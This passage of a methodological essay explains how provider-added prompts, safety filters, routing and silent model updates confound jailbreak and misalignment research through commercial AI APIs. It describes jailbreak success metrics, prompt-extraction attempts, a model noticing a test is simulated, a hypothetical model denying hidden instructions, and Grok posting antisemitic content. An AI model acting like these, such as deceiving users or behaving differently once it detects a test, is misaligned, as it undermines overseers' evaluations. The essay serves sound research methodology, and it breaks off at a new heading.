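# Hidden prompts, filters and model updates behind commercial AI services as a problem for safety research

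## What a commercial API adds to a model, and why it matters for research

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one fragment after another. Most people who use one never have a copy of it. The model runs on servers controlled by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and users reach it over the internet through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to the model and receive answers. In much of the research on the safety of these models, researchers send prompts through the API, record the answers and draw conclusions about the model.

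The provider of a commercial API runs other software between the prompt and the answer. It may add its own instructions before the researcher's text, screen the request and the reply, or send the request to a different model from the one the researcher named. It may also change any of this from week to week. A result that seems to come from the model may therefore come from the software around it, and the researcher often has no direct way to tell.

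### Refusals, jailbreaks and misalignment results

Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. The model may write the refusal itself, or a separate filter may stop the exchange.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt built to get around a system's safeguards and obtain content the system would normally refuse. It distinguishes jailbreak evaluations from safety evaluations. A safety evaluation sends a harmful request in plain form. A jailbreak evaluation sends the same request after an attack has transformed it, for example by wrapping it in role-play, and checks whether the system's behaviour gets worse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack yields an answer that a judge rates harmful. The benchmark also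 uses a paired score, the resilience gap, which is the share of acceptable answers to the plain requests minus the share for the transformed ones.

A misalignment result is a finding that a model behaves in a way its developers did not intend, often when nobody has asked it for anything forbidden. The model might lie about what it did, work around an instruction, or encourage a user's delusion. Researchers usually report these results as rates too, giving the share of trials in which the behaviour appeared.

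### Why researchers use these services anyway

The strongest models are available only through commercial services. Their developers keep the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, on their own servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls such models "closed-weight" and describes black-box access, in which an evaluator can send queries and read outputs but cannot inspect anything inside, as typical of most third-party evaluations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. But Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, which makes them a poor substitute for researchers who want to know what the most capable current systems will do. Access through a provider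 can be limited. OpenAI's documentation page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists routes for sending the model text and images and getting text back, but marks fine-tuning (further training by the customer) as unsupported. The API does have advantages over the chat page. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that it lets researchers run larger experiments more cheaply and gives them more control over settings. They also caution that ordinary users use the chat page, which can have layers of its own.

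### The path of one request

Suppose a researcher's program sends a request containing a model name, a few settings and a list of messages. The first message is a system prompt, which gives instructions before the user's message, and the second is a question from an imaginary user. The order of the steps below is illustrative, since some providers may screen a request before formatting it and others after.

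A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, so it cannot take a list as input. The chat template is the code that turns the list into that sequence and adds markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers who run open-weight models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models built on the same base that expect different markers. Both would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates also append a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

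The provider can add its own text to the same sequence. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI mentions system messages as one way it may adapt a model in its consumer products, and commits to further transparency when the adaptation is significant. The template combines the provider's text and the researcher's into one sequence, so the answer depends on both.

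An input filter, which is a separate classifier, then inspects the request and can block it, in which case the main model may never run. If the request passes, a router sends it to a machine that holds a model. The model name in the request does not always refer to one fixed set of weights. For instance, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, it routed the name gpt-5.6 to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Some providers also send flagged requests to a different, usually weaker, model, an arrangement known as a fallback.

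The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, the sampling code picks one, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Because the picking is partly random, the same request can produce different answers. Some APIs accept a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but Microsoft promises only a "best effort" for its version and does not guarantee identical results.

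An output filter may inspect the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can end the stream midway with the label "refusal".

Finally, the text goes back to the researcher's program along with some metadata. OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, lists fields including a model name, a timestamp, token counts and a reason for stopping, which can be a natural end, a length limit or a content filter. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the API sends an ordinary successful response, with the refusal recorded in the stop reason and the policy category in a further field. A research script that saves only the text and watches for error codes will miss this, and the researcher may count the classifier's refusals as the model's.

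A caller sees these steps very unevenly:

| Step | What the caller can usually see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The messages as sent | The finished sequence that reached the model |
| Provider-added text | The caller's own system prompt | The provider's additions |
| Input filter | A stop reason or error when it blocks | How close other requests came to a block |
| Choice of model | A model name in the response | Proof of which weights ran |
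| Generation | The requested settings, sometimes token probabilities | Hardware, numerical precision, sampling code |
| Output filter | A stop reason when it intervenes | The text it held back |

Some outside evaluators get more access than ordinary API users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies seeing how the safety filters respond to prompts and outputs as grey-box access, a level between ordinary querying and full access to the model. OpenAI has deprecated the "system fingerprint", a field that identifies the backend configuration, so ordinary users may be losing one way to notice when that configuration changes.

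### Two different claims about jailbreaks

A bare model is the trained weights alone. A deployed system is those weights plus everything the provider runs around them when answering a request, such as added prompts, filters and routing. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to run on either, and expect systems with guardrails to resist attacks better than bare models.

People easily confuse the claim that a model can be jailbroken with the claim that a service can be, partly because the model and the service often share a name. The first claim is about the bare model and the second is about the deployed system on the day of the test, so they need different evidence.

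A successful attack through the API shows that the service can be made to produce harmful text. It is also strong evidence that the model can, because some model must have written that text. Researchers still need to show that the named model wrote it and that the provider's added text did not help the attack.

Researchers learn much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, because a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. A thousand requests blocked this way would provide good evidence about the filter but almost none about how the model itself would respond. This matters if the provider later relaxes the filter for trusted customers, or if another company offers the same model with weaker screening.

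An attack that works on bare weights may fail against the filters of a live service, so anyone making a claim about the service has to test the service itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, recommends putting the whole application behind a single endpoint and testing it as a black box, because the aim is to learn how it behaves in real use. I think that is the right method for claims about an application, but a researcher making a claim about the model needs the weights, or an arrangement with the provider that removes the other layers or at least records what they did.

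### What the answer depends on

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, offer a compact way to write the problem down. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the model a customer expects gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the provider's system returns that answer. The service is faithful if the two are equal for all the prompts the customer sends. Cai and colleagues have in mind providers that swap in a cheaper model, but the same notation works for every layer in the table. Written out, the answer is a random draw that depends on six things:

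y ~ P(y | x, a, f, w, s, t)

Here x is the prompt, including the researcher's own system prompt; a is the text the provider adds; f is the filters and what happens to requests they flag; w is the weights; s is the serving settings, including the chat template, sampling code and hardware; and t is the date. Serving settings can change while the weights stay fixed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster with the same weights. The date matters mostly because the provider can change a, f, w and s over time. It is a separate term because the date and the prompt are the only two of the six that the caller can always record.

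An experiment changes one of these on purpose and measures the effect. In jailbreak research it is usually x. The researcher compares plain requests with transformed ones and credits the difference to the attack. This works only if everything else stays the same, and any other term that changes unnoticed is a confound. Suppose the researcher sends the plain requests on Monday and the attacks on Thursday, and the provider tightens a filter on Wednesday. If the attacks fail, the data can't show whether the attack was weak or the filter was strong. Comparisons between companies are harder still because a, f, w and s all differ at once, so a ranking by attack success rate measured through commercial APIs compares services rather than models alone.

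A filter can also mislead researchers when it stays fixed. Maple and colleagues note that developers may train a system to recognise the look of a jailbreak and reject it even when the underlying request is harmless, so that the system does better under attack than without it. Here the change in the prompt did cause the change in the answer, so there is no confound in the sense above. But an outside test does not show whether a filter or the model's weights detected the jailbreak.

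### Attribution and reproducibility

That last difficulty is one of attribution, which means identifying which part of the system caused the behaviour. Reproducibility means that another person can obtain the same behaviour again. A result can be attributable without being reproducible, or reproducible without being attributable.

Suppose a researcher asks a model, through an API, whether it has received any instructions besides hers. It denies this in 95 of 100 trials, although other evidence shows that the provider does add instructions, and she reports that the model lies spontaneously. A second team repeats the test and gets 96 denials. If the provider's hidden text includes an instruction to deny that the text exists, the denials are still false and worth reporting, but she has wrongly attributed them to a disposition in the weights. More repetitions would not reveal the mistake, because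 every trial would include the same hidden text.

Suppose a team finds an attack that works on 40 of 100 requests in March. The provider shows the team its logs, which confirm that no filter or added text was involved, so the team correctly attributes the result to the model itself. In May, a colleague runs the same requests under the same model name, and the attack works on 3. The provider has put a new version behind the name and retired the old one, so nobody outside the company can check the team's attribution any more.

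The second case depends on whether the provider has committed to keeping the model behind a name fixed. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. A snapshot is a version that the provider commits to keeping fixed until it is retired, traditionally with a date in its name. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI updated the model behind its chat-latest alias on 24 June and again on 6 August 2026, and says it will keep doing so regularly.

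A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates with that generation and says it is a common misconception that the undated names can switch to newer snapshots.

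Even a genuine snapshot fixes w in the notation above but lets f and s change. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay constant, but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and says that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to act differently.

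## Text the provider adds to the prompt

A prompt can contain text that the researcher didn't write. The chat template adds some wherever the model runs, including on the researcher's own machine. A company that hosts a model can add more on its servers. OpenAI says in its Model Spec that it "may insert system messages into the input" to steer the model, and that developers using the API may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

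OpenAI also wants its models to rank instructions by source. System messages come only from OpenAI and outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. A researcher who uses the API counts as a developer, however her software labels her instructions, so the model should follow OpenAI's text over hers wherever they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, keeps this order.

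### Dates and default instructions in chat templates

Many chat templates write a date into the prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the templates of six open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI. All six put a date before the user's message, next to a line giving the model's knowledge cutoff. Five take the date from the computer's clock, so the same request produces a different prompt each day. The sixth, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, uses 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date.

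A template can also contain a default system prompt, which it uses only when the caller has not written one. IBM's Granite and Mistral's model keep the date inside this default. If a researcher adds a one-line system prompt, it replaces the whole default, including the date. If refusals then differ with and without her line, either the line or the loss of the default may have caused the difference. She would need to add the default text back by hand to find out which.

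### How much a date changes

Zahran and colleagues then measured how changing only the date affects test results. They ran the six models, which have between 3 and 24 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: multiple-choice exam questions from four subjects of MMLU, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, instructions with checkable requirements from IFEval (such as using no commas), and short programming tasks from HumanEval. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. When they repeated a run with the same date, every answer was identical to the last character, so any difference between runs with different dates was an effect of the date.

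The researchers tested 24 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 96 test items. They ran every item with nine different dates in the prompt, all between 2024 and 2026 (a baseline and eight chosen at random), and compared all 36 pairs of dates. A median of 6.6% of items switched between correct and incorrect when the date changed, and 23.7% did in the most sensitive combination. The average score changed little, by a median of 2.3 percentage points.

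These two numbers are compatible because switches in opposite directions cancel in an average. Take a test of ten items. On Monday the model gets items 1 to 6 right and scores 60%. On Tuesday, with a new date in the prompt, it gets items 5 and 6 wrong, but items 7 and 8 come out right. The score is still 60%, although four of the ten results have changed. In general, if r items go from right to wrong and g go from wrong to right, out of n items,

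share of items that switch = (r + g) / n

change in score = |g − r| / n

The date is unrelated to the questions, so there is little reason to expect it to make the answers mostly better or mostly worse. In the study's typical case, about six of the 96 items switched between right and wrong, perhaps four in one direction and two in the other. The average score would barely change, but a researcher studying the particular items a model failed would get a somewhat different list each day.

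The models differed a good deal. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. Batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together, serves as a comparison because it can slightly change the arithmetic without changing the prompt.

| Model | Items switching between two dates in 2024–2026 | Items switching from one day to the next | Items switching when only batch size changes | Answers not identical between two dates |
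|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items, about the same as changing the batch size (4.2%). So the date is probably not special, and almost any small disturbance may have a similar effect on some of these models. But a careful researcher can keep the batch size constant and would know if she changed it, whereas the date changes without any action on her part.

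Some changes of date can also shift a model's average accuracy. The team screened all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 for those that most altered each model's output, and added them to the comparison. The median gap in accuracy between the two dates whose results differed most was 6.2 points. The largest gap was 24 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, which scored 49.0% under one date and 72.9% under another. No date in the period produced a statistically significant loss against the baseline, but dates far outside it did for the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, mostly because it began to refuse ordinary exam questions.

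The most important result for jailbreak research is that many attacks on Llama-3.2-3B failed when the date was changed. The team took 786 attack prompts, from six families of attack, that had succeeded against this model with the date set to 26 April 2026. All 786 succeeded again when rerun with that date. At each of eight other random dates from 2024 to 2026, between 15% and 32% of them failed. Across the eight dates, 54.3% failed at least once, but only 2.5% failed every time. Llama-3.1-8B was less sensitive to the date, with 84% to 90% of the attacks that worked at the original date still working at another plausible date.

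The experiment started with attacks that succeeded on 26 April, so it could detect only successes turning into failures. Attacks that failed that day might succeed on another, offsetting some or all of the losses, as in the ten-item example. The finding therefore doesn't show that the overall attack success rate falls by 15 to 32% when the date changes. It does show that a saved jailbreak may not work the next time someone tries it, even though nobody has patched anything.

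The date affected some other safety measurements but not all. Zahran and colleagues found no statistically significant change, at any plausible date, in how often the six models refused harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The date had more effect on small classifiers that use Llama-3.2-3B's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. One type missed 2.4% of harmful prompts at the date used to train it, and 3.7 to 4.4% at the plausible dates that shift the model's output most. The date also affected how GPT-5.4 graded another model's answers. When it compared answers to the same instruction under two plausible dates, it picked a winner in 61 to 73% of the cases where the answers differed.

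The team inspected eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found that none sets a fixed date in the prompt by default. Four save the finished prompt, mostly in optional logs or caches. Of 16 conference papers that used models whose templates read the current date from the clock, 13 named the graphics processor, but none gave the date in the prompt.

All of these results come from open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, where they could see the whole prompt. They show that models can be sensitive to a few words of irrelevant text, but not what a closed service inserts or how strongly a much larger model would react. The largest of the six models, Mistral-24B, was the least sensitive, but the second largest, gpt-oss-20B, was the second most sensitive, so the results give no basis for assuming that larger models avoid the problem.

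### What OpenAI adds on its servers

A simple test shows that at least one closed service adds the date to prompts. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API on 15 August 2025 and getting back the correct date. A model's weights cannot contain the date of a request made after training, and Willison had not supplied it, so something in the service must have added it. When he repeated the question with his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right date in French, so his instruction had not replaced the hidden text.

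An older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, suggests that the practice may predate GPT-5. A developer sent GPT-4o models messages only a few tokens long. In one case the model answered "Yes, that's correct!" and described its knowledge cutoff, as if the prompt had mentioned it. The API reported 11 input tokens, the number the developer had sent. If OpenAI did insert a line about the cutoff, the token count did not include it. This evidence is weaker than Willison's, because the model could have learned during training to mention its cutoff.

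The inserted date can override the researcher's own. In February 2026 a developer reported such a case on the same forum, in a post titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing a scheduling program and instructed four models to always treat 6 February as the current date. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models gave 6 February as the date. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini gave 12 February, and its answer stated that the developer's instruction conflicted with the system message and that it was following the system message. The post gives only one answer per model, but gpt-5-mini's explanation matches the ranking in the Model Spec. Comparing gpt-5-mini with the other three on this task would partly measure how each handles a conflict that the developer did not create.

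A date added by the provider causes a worse problem for misalignment research, because it can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (Petersson, 2025) describes this problem in tests at the company Andon Labs, which place a model in a simulated situation with its own calendar. In one test, the simulated date was 10 August 2026, while the date from OpenAI was 17 September 2025. In its reasoning, gpt-5-mini noted the conflict and considered asking whether it should simulate a start in August 2026. Petersson reports that after noticing the simulation, the model began to question other parts of it.

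Models may behave differently when they have signs that they are in a test, and a date that the provider inserts into the prompt can be one of those signs. If a model behaves well in a simulation with this clue, the researcher can't be sure that it would have behaved as well without it. The same test on a service that inserts no date could give a different result even if the two models had the same dispositions.

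### Safety reminders

Some inserted text repeats the provider's safety rules. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, deploys this model in its API with a "fixed system prompt prefix" that reminds the model of the company's safety policy. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a programming model, which xAI sells through its API and through other companies.

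A reminder of this kind makes a failed jailbreak harder to interpret. If an attack on Grok 4 Fast fails through the API, the cause may be the model's training or the rules just added to the prompt. xAI itself treats the prompt as a possible factor. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answers harmful requests in the API and on the web, and discusses the effect of putting the refusal policy in the system prompt.

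The provider can also train the refusal policy into the model's weights. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model on examples that reason about the policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests to improve the boundary between them. An API customer may be unable to tell a refusal that comes from training from one that comes from a reminder added to the prompt.

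A provider may also send different instructions for different users. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that it created the system level partly so that rules can vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. Two people could type the same words into the same product and the model could receive different prompts. The Model Spec does not show that any particular account received a particular instruction.

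### The Grok incidents of 2025

xAI has blamed prompt changes for several episodes in which Grok, its chatbot, behaved badly in public. In February 2025 the chatbot briefly censored sources that described Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

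In May, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts from then on.

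In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added a line to the bot's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Many observers blamed that line, and xAI removed it on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The next day Musk attributed the posts to the bot being "too compliant to user prompts".

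xAI then gave a third account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. Late on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, and they stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. In the company's statement, which Willison reproduced on 12 July, xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

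Willison pointed out that the first of those passages did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published, so people who had tried to diagnose the problem from the public prompt had been working from an incomplete text. xAI's explanation is more convincing than the two earlier ones because it rests on experiments with the system itself, but outsiders cannot repeat those experiments because they have no copy of the system.

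The prompt alone may not explain Grok's posts. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to a system prompt does not make other companies' models produce racism and praise for Nazis. If Bicking is right, Grok's training must have made it unusually easy to prompt into such output. The ablations do not contradict this. They compare different prompts on the same weights, so they can show that the old instructions triggered the posts, but not how another model would have reacted to them. Running the three passages on several companies' models would test Bicking's claim more fairly. Until someone does that, it seems reasonable to attribute the posts to both the prompt and the weights.

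The May and July statements concern the bot on X, so a researcher who tested Grok through the API on 8 July would probably have missed the behaviour. In July, people could still use Grok privately after xAI froze its X account, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Within days, xAI also said that it had "tweaked the prompts" to correct behaviour in the newly released Grok 4, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Researchers who compared Grok 4's answers before and after that change could have mistaken the effect of the new prompt for a change in the model.

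### Asking a model for its hidden prompt

People have tried to learn what a provider inserts by asking the model to repeat everything before the user's message. They have published many of the resulting texts, including several for GPT-5. These texts are weak evidence, though parts of them are probably accurate.

The text Willison published, extracted by another user, gives the date, describes the model as an assistant "accessed via an API" and sets a target of 3 on a ten-point scale of "oververbosity". On the same day, a developer posted another version on OpenAI's forum in a complaint titled *TO OPENAI*. It has the same date and description of the model, but adds a knowledge cutoff and advice to avoid heavy formatting, and has no verbosity scale. A text for gpt-5.2 in the forum thread of February 2026 includes the scale along with rules about emojis and tone. The published versions don't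 show whether OpenAI inserted different texts on different requests or each person received a partial or altered copy of one text.

A model recites its hidden prompt the same way it produces any other answer, by predicting one token after another. It can copy the text accurately, but it can also leave out a sentence or make up a plausible one. The words may also come from somewhere other than the hidden prompt. When a user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that can search the web, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online. After the May incident, Grok gave its own version of the offending instruction, which was to reflect a certain view "even if the query is unrelated". This fits what the bot did, but the model could have invented it. The news article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing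 white genocide into conversations* cautions that Grok is not a reliable source on the matter.

Researchers learn even less from a refusal. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should keep the exact wording of system messages private by default and should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. A model that follows these rules gives the same refusal whether the hidden text is long, short or absent.

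Repeating the question in fresh conversations helps to rule out one-off inventions, but a model can also produce the same invention every time. It is better to check a detail that the model could get only from the hidden text. The date is one such detail, since it changes daily and the researcher can check it against a calendar. Willison tried something similar when he asked GPT-5 to explain its "oververbosity settings", and it answered that the current setting was about 3 out of 10. His question contained the unusual word but not the number, so the match supports the extracted text. However, it was only one answer, and a model that tends to be concise might well have given a low number anyway.

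## Filters on inputs and outputs

Text that a provider adds to the prompt influences what the model writes, whereas a filter can block the answer altogether. A researcher may then mistake the block for a refusal by the model.

### How the filters work

The classifier in an input filter is usually a model trained to sort text into categories. It scores the request for each kind of harm it covers, such as violence or weapons. The service blocks the request if any score exceeds a threshold. An output filter scores the answer in the same way, either as a whole or piece by piece.

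Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as one formula:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The input filter returns the prompt unchanged if it classifies the prompt as safe. Otherwise it returns either ⊥, a symbol for a block, or a fixed reply. The output filter treats the model's answer in the same way. An attack succeeds against this pipeline only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and a judge rates the answer as harmful.

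A block on the output, unlike one on the input, gives some information about the model, because the model must have written something that the classifier scored as harmful. The model probably did not refuse, or refused only in part. A study that records every block as a refusal will therefore count some requests that the model answered as refusals.

### The forms a block can take

When a filter blocks a prompt, the service often returns an error. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, which returns HTTP status 400, the general code for a bad request, when a prompt triggers the filter (Microsoft, *Content filtering overview*).

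Some of these errors look like programming mistakes. In August 2025, a developer posted a GPT-5 error in the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* The error had the type "invalid_request_error" and a message saying that OpenAI had flagged the prompt under its usage policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes another GPT-5 safety error, which was missing from OpenAI's API documentation, and an error from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "Content Exists Risk", which labels correctly formatted requests as invalid. A script that discards failed requests as technical faults would drop all of these from the data, and the attack success rate would cover only the requests that the filter let through.

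A service can also report a block inside a successful response, as Anthropic does with the stop reason "refusal". Azure marks a filtered answer with the finish reason "content_filter" and usually returns no text. If the service streams the answer in pieces as the model writes it, the text may break off partway. Anthropic tells developers to discard such partial answers, but a safety researcher should probably save them because they show what the model had begun to write.

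A filter is hardest to recognise when it replaces the model's answer with a stock sentence. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, gives the example "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". Models also write sentences like this themselves, so researchers cannot tell from the text alone whether it came from the filter or the model.

In April 2026, a Microsoft employee found that a GPT-5.4 model on Azure had begun to answer every message, even "hi", with an apology that it could not assist (He, 2026, *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded*). Neither the code nor the system prompt had changed. A Microsoft moderator replied that the cause seemed to be a content filter setting for the GPT-5 series. This diagnosis is tentative, because turning off the web search tool had also solved the problem. Anyone measuring refusals on that deployment that day would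 have recorded a rate near 100%.

### What the main providers apply

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe their filters in public documentation, including OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and Google's *Safety settings*. The filters' default settings differ a great deal between companies.

| Provider | On by default | What a caller can switch off | What the response reveals |
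|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk checks on requests, with extra checks for some biology and cybersecurity requests | No switch documented | An error code, or only a delay |
| Anthropic | Classifiers on recent models, covering several policy areas | No switch documented | A stop reason and usually a policy category |
| Google (Gemini API) | Protections against core harms such as child endangerment | The adjustable filters, which are already off for Gemini 2.5 and later; not the core protections | An error code giving the kind of block |
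| Microsoft Azure | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm; jailbreak detection on prompts; copyright checks on answers | All of these policies are configurable, according to Microsoft | An error or finish reason, with optional severity levels |

A test with default settings measures different things on different services. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers the model safe enough without them, so most refusals by a recent Gemini model should come from the model itself. On Azure, the same test also measures the effects of four harm filters and a jailbreak detector. A researcher who compares Gemini with a GPT model on Azure at default settings is therefore comparing a lightly filtered model with a more heavily filtered one.

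Filter settings with the same name can also work differently. The Gemini API blocks text according to the probability that it is unsafe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the company's cloud platform uses both probability and severity by default. In Google's example, a classifier might give "The robot punched me" a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second sentence more severe.

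Old studies are easier to repeat on the cloud platform because Google does not update the configurable filters for model versions it has already released. This commitment does not cover the filters that customers cannot adjust, which may still change. With the configurable filters off, the platform returns no harm scores, so researchers cannot see which requests the filters would have blocked.

OpenAI's checks can depend on an account's history. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly exceed a high threshold, it returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay a streamed answer while it runs further checks. For models it rates as posing high or critical cybersecurity risk, it adds blocks on individual requests from customers whose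 data it does not retain.

Account restrictions are a problem for jailbreak research, which consists largely of sending requests that look like abuse. Suppose a team tests ten attacks in order and OpenAI restricts its account after the sixth. The last four attacks will look weak however effective they are. A second team with a new account could test the same attacks in reverse order and reach the opposite ranking. A random order would at least avoid favouring particular attacks.

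Anthropic's policy categories matter especially for misalignment research. Two cover cybersecurity and biology, and a general one covers other areas of its usage policy. Another, "reasoning_extraction", covers requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic says a common trigger is a scratchpad section that the model fills in before answering. Researchers often use such scratchpads to look for signs of deception, so the classifier may block their experiments. A further category, "frontier_llm", covers help with developing competing AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can also block harmless machine-learning work. A researcher testing whether a model deliberately underperforms on AI research tasks therefore has to rule out these blocks before attributing poor results to the model.

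Anthropic's filters also vary by model and customer. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with a newer Claude model on hacking requests would therefore partly measure the newer model's additional classifiers. Anthropic also blocks fewer requests from security professionals approved under its *Cyber Verification Program*, so two people can send the same request to the same model and get different results.

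Azure gives researchers the most detail. Microsoft offers annotations that report a severity level for each harm category, even for filters the customer has set not to block. A researcher could turn off blocking where Microsoft allows it, keep the annotations on, and record both the model's answer and whether the filter would have blocked it.

When Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still goes through, unfiltered, and the response carries an error message in its filter results. A jailbreak might work only during such an outage, and a researcher who has not saved the filter results may report the weakness without knowing that it lasted only a few minutes.

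### Telling a filter block from a model refusal

The best evidence of a block is a field that the provider sets to identify one. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a classifier's block has the stop reason "refusal", failed input checks return 400 errors, and the model's own refusals are returned as ordinary text. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published in June, states that the model's own refusals also have the stop reason "refusal". It tells developers to check the policy category to see which classifier acted. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since June, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Because the category can be empty, it is worth saving the number of output tokens as well. Zero output tokens would mean that the refusal contained no text from the model.

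Without such fields, researchers have to rely on the wording of the response. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes "system-level" refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from "model-level" refusals, which it identifies by phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters of the answer. This works if every system-level block arrives without text. A stock sentence from a filter would match the same phrases and be counted as the model's refusal.

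Repeating a refused request can help show whether the model or a filter refused it, because a model's own refusals tend to vary between runs, while a filter's stock message stays the same. The test isn't conclusive, because some models have also learned stock refusals. A refusal that discusses details of the request is stronger evidence that a language model wrote it.

An empty answer does not prove that a filter acted. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes ends its turn without writing anything, typically after receiving tool results. The stop reason is then "end_turn", the same as for a complete answer. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much a filter contributes to the refusals credited to it, counts all empty responses as refusals to account for blocks by the provider. That rule is reasonable for single harmful prompts, but in tests where a model uses tools, it could miscount other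 empty answers as refusals.

### How studies count blocked requests

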